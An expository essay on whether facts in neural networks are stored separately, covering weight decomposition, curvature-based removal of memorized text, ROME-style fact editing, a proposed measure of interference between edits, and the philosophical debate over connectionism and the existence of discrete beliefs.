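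The model had 67 million parameters and four layers. Its decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 were important for any one token. With all the pieces and without the remainder, the model's error on new text was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important pieces, the error was between 2.94 and 3.02. This increase is larger than it looks, because the original model had already reached that level of error after about a tenth of its training.

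The adversarial tests were less favourable. A 20-step search for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces to remove produced a divergence of 0.83 between the reduced and original models' predictions, and a 160-step search produced a divergence of 25. Some combinations were therefore not safe to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, so it is unclear how much of this is a failure.

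Many of the pieces have recognizable roles, such as helping to detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". Bushnaq and colleagues used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. These roles are operations that the model applies to many texts, not single facts. On average, a piece was important for about one token in 49, which is far too often for an item such as someone's birthplace, although the rarest pieces could be that specific. The decomposition also omitted the model's embeddings, which hold more than half its parameters. Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers could store facts in their embeddings.

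The procedure used to find the pieces is trained to favour rarely used ones, so finding such pieces does not by itself show that the network was already divided that way. The evidence for that division is that the pieces also reproduce the model's behaviour, though so far only approximately. Bushnaq and colleagues note that one first has to accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

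### Memorized text and flat directions

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied whether memorized material can be separated from general abilities as a whole, rather than item by item. They used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises as its weights move in a given direction.

For a single memorized passage, the loss has high curvature along some directions in weight space, because a small change along them spoils the recitation. Different passages depend on different directions, so the loss averaged over many passages is almost flat along directions that matter greatly to one of them. Suppose each of 1,000 inputs to a linear memory has a component of length 3 along its own direction and a component of length 1 along a direction they all share. If the loss is half the squared error, the curvature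 for one input is 9 along its own direction and 1 along the shared one. Averaged over all the inputs, the curvature is 0.009 along each input's own direction and still 1 along the shared one.

Merullo and colleagues estimated average curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. For each feed-forward matrix, they computed one covariance matrix for the activations entering it and another for the error gradients at its output. If $v_j$ and $u_i$ are the principal directions of these two matrices, with sizes $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$, the weights can be written as

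$W = \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top$

and the estimated curvature for each term is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. They kept the terms with the highest curvature, up to a chosen share of the total, and deleted the others. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, they kept 60% of the curvature in two matrices in each of three layers.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
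| Memorized historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Logical reasoning, relative to the original score | 100% | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 100% | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 100% | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | 66–74% |

The edit removed most recitation without a list of passages to remove, though the experimenters did use memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. It left reasoning nearly intact. In one word problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly but made an arithmetic error, adding 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

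The effect on factual recall was between the effects on recitation and reasoning, and accuracy fell much less for common facts than for rare ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies dropped by 78%, while accuracy on some of the most frequent kinds of fact hardly changed. This fits the averaging argument, since a fact that appears often contributes more to the average curvature.

The model-editing method ROME steers its changes towards directions that ordinary text rarely uses. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that rare facts depend heavily on those same directions, so tests on common facts could miss much of the damage from an edit.

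Memorized text is only partly separable from other text. In one layer, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions only 23% more strongly than other text did, so both kinds of text use them. In the language model, deleting the smallest components of the weight matrices, without considering curvature, reduced recitation of the training passages about as well as the curvature-based edit did. Because that edit deletes memorized passages in bulk, it gives no evidence that one passage is separable from another.

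### Why directions in activations are not enough

Much research on the contents of language models uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, selected for each input from a large collection. Researchers have found many directions that respond to a recognizable subject, but this is not enough to conclude that the model stores its knowledge of each subject separately.

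The two-weight memory shows that two inputs can be perfectly separable even when the items stored for them interfere. An ideal autoencoder for those inputs would have one direction for (1, 0) and another for (0.6, 0.8), with exactly one active each time. But an ordinary correction to one item still shifts the other's answer by 0.6 times as much. The autoencoder would also describe the inputs the same way before and after training on the second item destroyed the first item's answer, because that training changes only the weights.

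A direction that responds to the Space Needle represents part of a prompt, and a direction for Seattle represents the answer to many prompts. The stored item is the association between them, which depends on how the weights connect the first direction to the second. Goodfire, the company that decomposed the 67-million-parameter model, makes the more general point that reading a model's activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them.

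Transcoders come closer, because they learn to predict a layer's output from its input. But they replace the layer's computation with a simpler one of a different form, so their parts don't correspond directly to parts of the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues report that their own method needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when they trained and tested the methods on matching objectives. Directions found in activations may still help researchers choose where to edit, but showing that stored items are separate in the weights requires changing the weights for one item and checking the others.

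### Separability as a degree

Such a check produces a number. For a change aimed at item $i$, the disturbance to item $j$ could be defined as

$D(i \to j) = \dfrac{|\Delta f_j|}{|\Delta f_i|}$

where $\Delta f$ is the change in an item's output. A value of 0 means that item $j$ stayed as it was, and 1 means that it moved as much as the target. For a small step of gradient descent, this is the size of the two items' overlap divided by the squared length of item $i$'s gradient. The fraction in ROME's formula is the same quantity for one edited layer, apart from its sign.

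Changing one item's answer can disturb a second item more than an equal change to the second disturbs the first. If two items have the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0), moving the answer for (1, 0) by 1 moves the answer for (2, 0) by 2, while moving the answer for (2, 0) by 1 moves the answer for (1, 0) by 0.5.

It also depends on the method and on the comparison items. The three edits that changed the answer for (0.6, 0.8) from 0.6 to −1 give these values:

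| Method | Disturbance to (1, 0) | Disturbance to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correction | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| ROME | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Projection away from (1, 0) | 0 | 1.25 |

A researcher who tested only (1, 0) would conclude that projection makes the target perfectly separable, but testing only (0, 1) would reverse the ranking of the methods. ROME's results on real facts also depended on which facts were compared.

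No method can avoid all of the disturbance. In every row of the table, 0.6 times the middle column plus 0.8 times the right-hand column equals 1, apart from rounding, because the target's answer is a fixed combination of the other two answers. It would therefore be useful to report both the disturbance a method causes and the least that any method could cause for the same comparison items. That minimum would describe the network and the chosen items rather than the method. For a single linear layer, ROME's formula gives the smallest possible total squared disturbance, but nobody has a formula as simple for a whole language model.

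The size of the change also matters, especially if researchers count wrong answers instead of measuring shifts in output. Suppose an answer counts as right if it has the right sign. An ordinary correction of 1.6 to the item (0.6, 0.8) leaves the answer for (1, 0) at 0.04, which is still right, but a correction of 1.7 would take it to −0.02, which is wrong. The number of lost items goes from zero to one, although the disturbance per unit of change is 0.6 in both cases. In networks with hidden layers, this ratio can change too, because the overlaps change along with the weights.

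In Wybitul and colleagues' biology experiment, weighted gradient ascent harmed performance on retained text most in the model trained without any masking, at every level of forgetting. Comparing the whole curves gives better evidence than a difference at a single, arbitrarily chosen level.

Finally, the measurement depends on what counts as changing the target. After edits guided by causal tracing, Guo and colleagues' models output a new sport, but probes could still detect the old one in the early layers. Dividing the disturbance to other items by the change in output would make such an edit look precise, though it disturbed so little partly because it left much of the target in place.

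## Does shared storage rule out separate beliefs?

People usually explain a person's actions by what that person believes and wants, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. They also talk as if beliefs were separate things a person can gain or lose one at a time. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like a network with superposed storage, beliefs do not exist.

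### The argument and its "if"

Their argument has three premises:

1. People ordinarily take beliefs to be functionally discrete, to have meanings, and to cause actions and other beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues call this cluster of assumptions propositional modularity.
2. In networks with superposed storage, nothing has all of these properties.
3. The mismatch is too great for beliefs to turn out to be some state of the network that people had merely described badly.

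If such networks give the best account of human belief and memory, then beliefs do not exist. Philosophers call this position eliminativism and compare beliefs to witches, whom people once blamed for local disasters.

The conclusion holds only if networks of this kind are right about people. Ramsey and colleagues thought it was too early to tell, and they offered no argument that the networks were right. They also pointed out that someone who finds it absurd to deny that there are beliefs can use the same argument as a reason to reject the networks.

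Catastrophic interference supports the backwards version of the argument. Ramsey and colleagues discuss the objection that a person can learn a single fact just by hearing it, whereas a network like theirs would need extensive retraining. People also forget an old list much less completely than McCloskey and Cohen's network did. Both differences are reasons to think that such a network is a poor model of human memory. Ramsey and colleagues reply, correctly, that their conditional would still be true. But if the network is a poor model, the conditional gives no reason to doubt that people have beliefs.

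Networks that forget less would be more plausible models of human memory, but whether they count against separate beliefs depends on how they reduce forgetting. Interleaved training can protect old items while they still share weights, so the argument from shared storage would still apply. If the brain instead avoids interference by giving new memories sparse patterns with little overlap, those memories are already closer to being discrete.

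### What people assume about beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues illustrate functional discreteness with a man named Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Most people find this story intelligible. Ramsey and colleagues accept that Henry could not have had the belief without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators, and that acquiring it may have led him to conclude that the keys weren't in his jacket. They claim only that once the background knowledge is in place, a single belief can come or go while the rest stay the same.

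Beliefs also have their effects because of what they mean. Someone who believes that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and then learns that there is, will typically conclude that it will be late. Such generalizations group people by the content of their beliefs, however much they differ in other ways.

An inference by Inspector Clouseau illustrates causal activity. A butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. People assume there is usually a fact about which beliefs he relied on, even if nobody knows it.

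A semantic network satisfies all these assumptions. Its designer can delete the node for one proposition and leave the others alone. A search through the network may also finish without activating the node for "cats have paws".

### Two networks trained on facts about animals

To illustrate a different kind of memory, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify 16 propositions as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the input units coded the animal in each proposition, and the other eight coded the feature. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

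| | Fur | Paws | Fleas | Legs | Scales | Fins | Gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | True | True | True | True | False | False | Not trained |
| Cats | True | True | True | Not trained | Not trained | False | False |
| Fish | Not trained | Not trained | False | False | True | True | True |

The trained network also gave the right answers for two propositions it had never received, "cats have legs" and "cats have scales". Each answer depends on all the hidden units and on many weights, each of which contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition helped produce an answer.

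They then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 propositions and one more, "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the extra proposition. Training on a few more or fewer propositions would have produced another set of weights. They therefore argued that the networks that store "dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a connectionist theory could describe, whereas folk psychology treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as belonging to a single psychological kind.

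The comparison is weak evidence about what adding a proposition does, because Network B was apparently not made by teaching Network A one more fact. Two networks that start from different random weights will usually end up with different weights even if they learn the same propositions. Ramsey and colleagues needed a control network trained on the original 16 propositions. Better still, they could have continued training Network A with "fish have eggs" mixed in and recorded how much each weight changed.

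The networks also have something in common. A single inequality describes every setting of Network A's weights that produces an output above 0.9 for "dogs have fur". These settings form a region in the space of possible weights, much as the solutions for one item in the two-weight memory form a line. An eliminativist could object that the inequality only restates how the network behaves, and that it would have to be rewritten for a network with five hidden units. It is therefore a weak answer to the point about psychological kinds, but it gives a clear meaning to forgetting a single proposition, in which the weights leave that proposition's region while staying inside the regions for all the others.

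### Do people assume anything about how beliefs are stored?

Several critics reject the claim that folk psychology conflicts with any particular way of storing information. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that people think of beliefs as internal causes of behaviour, but denies that they share any view of the mechanism. As evidence, she cites research on children, who have the concepts of belief and desire by age six or seven but show no sign of having opinions about cognitive architecture.

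Egan also finds a gap in the reasoning. The argument concludes that beliefs cannot act separately because a network has no separate part for each one, which assumes that a state must be a separate part to act separately. Her counterexample is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which plays a distinct role in heredity even though, she says, the chemical structure that realizes it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. The example is unfortunate, because a change to a single letter of DNA causes the disease, and the chemical effect of that change is well understood.

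A better example comes from an objection that Ramsey and colleagues themselves report. A word processor may scatter one sentence over many memory addresses, making it hard to find by inspecting the hardware, but a user can still delete that sentence and leave the others intact.

The computer can do this because it keeps track of which addresses hold which sentence. If no change to a network's weights could remove one belief and leave the others, Henry's kind of forgetting would be impossible in that network, whatever people think about mechanisms. Egan's objection therefore doesn't settle the matter by itself. It changes the question from whether each belief has its own part to whether beliefs can change and act separately, which is harder to answer by looking at a list of weights.

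In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Radu Bogdan presents a similar objection as a dilemma. He argues that propositional modularity might require only that some mechanism implements beliefs. People probably assume this, but a distributed network could be that mechanism. Alternatively, it might require the mechanism to work by manipulating sentence-like structures. Networks would then conflict with propositional modularity, but there is no good evidence that people assume beliefs work this way. Bogdan adds that if people relied on introspection, their spontaneous thoughts would seem too loose and unorganized to suggest a system of neatly structured sentences.

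Ramsey and colleagues could reply that the Clouseau example lies between the two options. It requires a fact about which belief was active, which is a stronger requirement than having some mechanism but a weaker one than having sentences in the head.

The philosopher Andy Clark went further and denied that folk psychology has to treat beliefs as straightforward causes. Stich (1994) replied in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*, that nobody can discover what ordinary people assume about belief without empirical research. He included himself among the philosophers who had tried. Without that research, the argument can show at most that people find the stories about Henry and Clouseau intelligible.

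### Holism about belief

A different objection is that beliefs were never very discrete. In Egan's version of the story, Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone. He also stops believing that he has unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. These count as distinct beliefs, so he has lost more than one.

Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, argues that a belief can explain an action only against a background of other beliefs, desires and skills. If the background changed enough, the belief would have different content and effects. Corbi therefore thinks that beliefs are only partly discrete, and that a network could have this partial discreteness too. He suggests that a network can usually store a new input by changing its connections only slightly.

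That suggestion overstates what the networks of 1989 could do, but it may be accurate for networks whose earlier training has prepared them for the new material.

Holism also justifies only the changes that ought to follow from an edit, not spillover onto unrelated facts. Forgetting that he unplugged the phone gives Henry a reason to expect calls, but no reason to change his mind about whether kangaroos are marsupials. Likewise, learning that 2 + 5 is 7 gives nobody a reason to forget that 1 + 5 is 6. We can therefore still defend a weaker version of modularity, in which a belief can change along with the beliefs that depend on it while unrelated ones stay the same.

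### Where a network might keep discrete beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might contain a hidden code that stores each proposition separately, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely. Methods for editing facts and for decomposing weights now provide some relevant evidence. The pieces of weights found so far mostly perform operations on many texts, so they are not the code the critics had in mind.

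Some critics proposed that a belief is the pattern of activation its proposition produces in the hidden units. For "dogs have fur", Network A's four hidden units had activations of 21%, 75%, 73% and 12%. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last much longer than activation patterns do. Someone may believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. People also hold thousands of beliefs at once, and nobody's network could hold thousands of activation patterns at the same time.

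The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, roughly, that the belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. A disposition lasts even when nothing triggers it, just as sugar remains soluble while it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions endure, but denied that they are separately active. They saw no way to say whether the network's disposition to respond to one proposition helps when it responds to another.

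The two proposals work better together. Egan argues that standing beliefs and currently active ones don't need the same explanation, and that older symbolic theories explained them differently too. A standing belief could be a disposition that depends on the weights, and it would be active when it produced its pattern on the way to a conclusion. Whether Clouseau used his belief that the hotel is closed would then depend on whether it became active and affected what came next.

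This idea cannot be tested on Network A, because the network never infers one proposition from another. It receives a proposition and outputs a number in a single pass, so the Clouseau question may lack a clear answer only because no inference takes place. A language model that reasons in steps is a better test case. If it writes that the hotel is closed before concluding that the butler is lying, an experimenter can alter that step and see whether the conclusion changes. This experiment would not settle the question for conclusions that the model reaches without a recognizable intermediate step.

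### Active weights and inactive beliefs

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel interpret the argument against separate beliefs as relying on the assumption that when the connections that encode one item are active, every other item encoded by the same connections must be active too. They attacked this assumption and presented a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted.

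The memory that gives 1 for the input (1, 1) and −1 for (1, −1) shows how the assumption can fail. Its weights are the sum of (0.5, 0.5), learned for (1, 1), and (−0.5, 0.5), learned for (1, −1). When the input is (1, 1), the first part contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so only the first item affects the answer even though both are stored in the same two weights.

The argument depends on the claim that nothing in the network is discrete. The two directions in weight space are discrete and are part of the network, so an eliminativist could not save the argument by objecting that the individual weights are distributed. A more serious limitation is that the two inputs are perpendicular. When they are not, the weights alone may not determine which item was active. The assumption is therefore false as a general rule, though Ramsey and colleagues could still be right about a particular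 network.

### Clark's test and the inspector

Clark tried to do without internal parts. As Stich explains it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark's proposal is that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls the emergency number would not have called without believing there had been a crash, but would still have called without believing that cats have fur. Clark called his position "dog-legged" realism because it first establishes that someone is the right sort of being to have beliefs, and then uses such comparisons to decide which beliefs were causes.

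Stich replied with the story of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau drew his conclusion from his belief about the train, and his belief about the hotel played no part. Without the belief about the train, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause.

This refutes the simple version of the test, but the difficulty has little to do with networks. If two people throw stones at a window and one stone arrives first, that stone breaks the window, even though the window would have broken without it. Observers can identify which stone broke the window by tracing each stone's path. For Clouseau, they would have to trace the steps of his reasoning. Where there are no steps to trace, as in Network A, Clark's comparisons give no answer in cases with a backup cause, and Stich's objection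 stands.

### Would a revised account of belief survive?

Showing that people are wrong about beliefs does not show that beliefs don't exist. When Copernicus corrected Ptolemy's badly mistaken theory of the planets, he did not conclude that there were no planets. Caloric, the fluid that chemists once thought was heat, is a different case, because nothing in the modern theory of heat resembles it. Ramsey and colleagues compared beliefs with caloric, but they admitted that no one had a general way to tell the two kinds of case apart and that the decision would be a judgment call.

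The philosopher William Lycan took the opposite view. He was willing to give up much of what people say about belief and still hold that the word refers to some information-bearing state of the mind. Ramsey and colleagues answered that this makes elimination too difficult. By the same reasoning, phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning things released, would exist, because it would be oxygen that earlier chemists had seriously misdescribed.

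Stich soon decided that this answer was mistaken. Inferring "there are no beliefs" from "much of what people say about beliefs is false" requires a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything people say about them, a few errors are enough to show that almost anything doesn't exist, including most of what current science describes. If a word can refer to something despite any number of errors about it, errors can never show that the thing doesn't exist. Stich came to think that no theory of reference is correct for such cases, and that eliminativism is therefore very probably neither true nor false.

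One of the people who proposed the argument therefore gave up its last step. His doubts do not affect the other premises, so a network might still lack some of the features people ordinarily expect beliefs to have. Whether to keep using the word "belief" is then partly a choice.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) makes such a choice for AI systems. He suggests refining the everyday categories into "generalized propositional attitudes", which would also cover states that aren't structured like sentences, such as a mouse's map-like representation of places.

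A map can have definite contents without having a separate part for each. It might place a pub 200 metres from a church and 300 metres from a school. A reader can get both distances from it exactly, but moving the pub will normally change both. If human beliefs are partly like this, some of the interference between them follows from how they represent the world, and Henry's story is a special case.

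### What it would take to forget one thing

Interference is weak evidence that a network has no separate items. Experimenters detect it when one answer gets worse as they train another, so they have to tell the two answers apart. Interference also depends on the training method, as the effects of interleaving show, and the same weights may allow one kind of change that alters a single answer and another kind that disturbs others too. Whether Henry's kind of forgetting is possible depends on whether any change to the weights would produce it.

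In the two-weight memory, the weights (1, −2) store both items. Changing them to (1, 0) makes item 2's answer wrong but leaves item 1's answer exactly right. This change also returns the memory to its state before it learned item 2.

For facts about dogs and cats, the hidden units turn out to matter. Without them, the score for a proposition would be a weighted sum of its inputs. Because the input for each proposition consists of a code for the animal and a code for the feature, the scores would have to satisfy

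$s(\text{dogs, fur}) = s(\text{dogs, paws}) + s(\text{cats, fur}) - s(\text{cats, paws})$

No change to the weights could then alter the score for "dogs have fur" and leave the other three scores as they were.

It might still change only one answer. Suppose all four scores are 3, which gives an output of about 0.95 with the usual S-shaped output unit. If the score for "cats have paws" rose to 9 and the other two stayed at 3, the score for "dogs have fur" would be −3, which gives an output of about 0.05. The network would now treat "dogs have fur" as false and the other three propositions as true, though its confidence that cats have paws would also have risen. So beliefs could be discrete if they are simply present or absent, even where degrees of confidence are not.

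Network A, however, has hidden units, so the equation does not apply to it. It has 73 adjustable numbers, made up of 68 weights and five biases (numbers added to a unit's input), but its three animals and seven features give only 21 combinations. A small change to those numbers can alter the output for one combination and, to a first approximation, keep the other 20 fixed, unless the gradient for that output is a weighted sum of the other gradients. Such a change probably exists, since there are far more numbers to adjust than outputs to control, but only a calculation with the actual weights could confirm it. Ramsey and colleagues did not look for one. If it exists, Network A meets the requirement set out in Henry's story, even though no part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur.

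In a language model, a change like Henry's would have to meet several conditions:

- The model no longer gives the fact in any wording, or uses it in reasoning.
- Whatever the model accepted only because of that fact goes too.
- Other facts about the same subject stay, along with everything unrelated.
- The loss is a loss of the fact and not just of the ability to report it, if Henry has "completely forgotten" in the strict sense.

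Current methods each meet only some of these conditions. ROME leaves most answers about other subjects alone, but it disturbs many facts about the edited subject and fails to make many of the changes that should follow from the edit. It also gives the model a new answer, as if someone had persuaded Henry that the keys were in the car. Unlearning is closer to forgetting, but retraining on related facts often brings back the lost ones. These failures are limits of the methods, and a better method might find a more selective change in the same weights.

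People may not meet the conditions either. Nobody has checked whether a real person in Henry's position lost exactly one belief, and learning a second list made Barnes and Underwood's subjects forget half of the first. If human memory fails these conditions, they aren't a fair test of whether a network has beliefs.

### Standards for belief in language models

Recent work on language models mostly sets other standards for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions for counting something inside a language model as a representation of belief. A candidate might be a direction in the model's activations that separates statements it treats as true from those it treats as false. The conditions are accuracy (the representation should generally track the truth), coherence (it should fit together across related statements), uniformity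 (it should work the same way across subjects) and use (the model should rely on it to produce its output). They also argue, from experimental work, that no single condition is a reliable guide on its own.

None of these conditions requires that a belief can be gained or lost on its own, and coherence sometimes requires related beliefs to change together. If an edit makes a model treat "DiCaprio is a Syrian citizen" as true, the model should also stop treating "the lead actor in *Titanic* is an American citizen" as true. An edit that perfectly changed a single answer could therefore produce something less like a belief than an edit that also changed a few others.

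Chalmers places dispositional beliefs in a network's weights and active ones in its activations. He proposes a long-term project of "thought logging", which would record an AI system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. The log would have separate entries, but the system wouldn't need a separate part for each, just as a map has no separate part for each distance someone can list from it. Logging which belief led to which decision would be harder, because it would require answering the Clouseau question for every decision, and in some cases the weights may not determine the answer.

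*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) contrasts Chalmers's project with language models, which process continuous vectors rather than discrete propositional units. The contrast is real, but it doesn't settle whether a network can have separate beliefs, because Network A also works with continuous quantities and each of its answers still counts as true or false.

Other writers hesitate to talk of beliefs for reasons unrelated to storage. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, finds it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare language model (the function that assigns probabilities to the next token). He considers it misleading to speak of the bare model's beliefs, because it is completely passive until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot, and it would be just as passive if every fact had its own weights.

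Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for matching internal representations or circuits with beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretation should start from behaviour. Given the relearning experiments, a behavioural standard would at least have to cover how the model responds to further training.

Behaving like a person may not be enough for having beliefs. Philosophers have imagined a robot that behaves just like a person by looking up its response to each of hundreds of millions of situations in a table. Clark was unwilling to count it as a believer. Changing one entry in the table would not affect any other, so if Clark was right, a system can store items completely separately and still have no beliefs.
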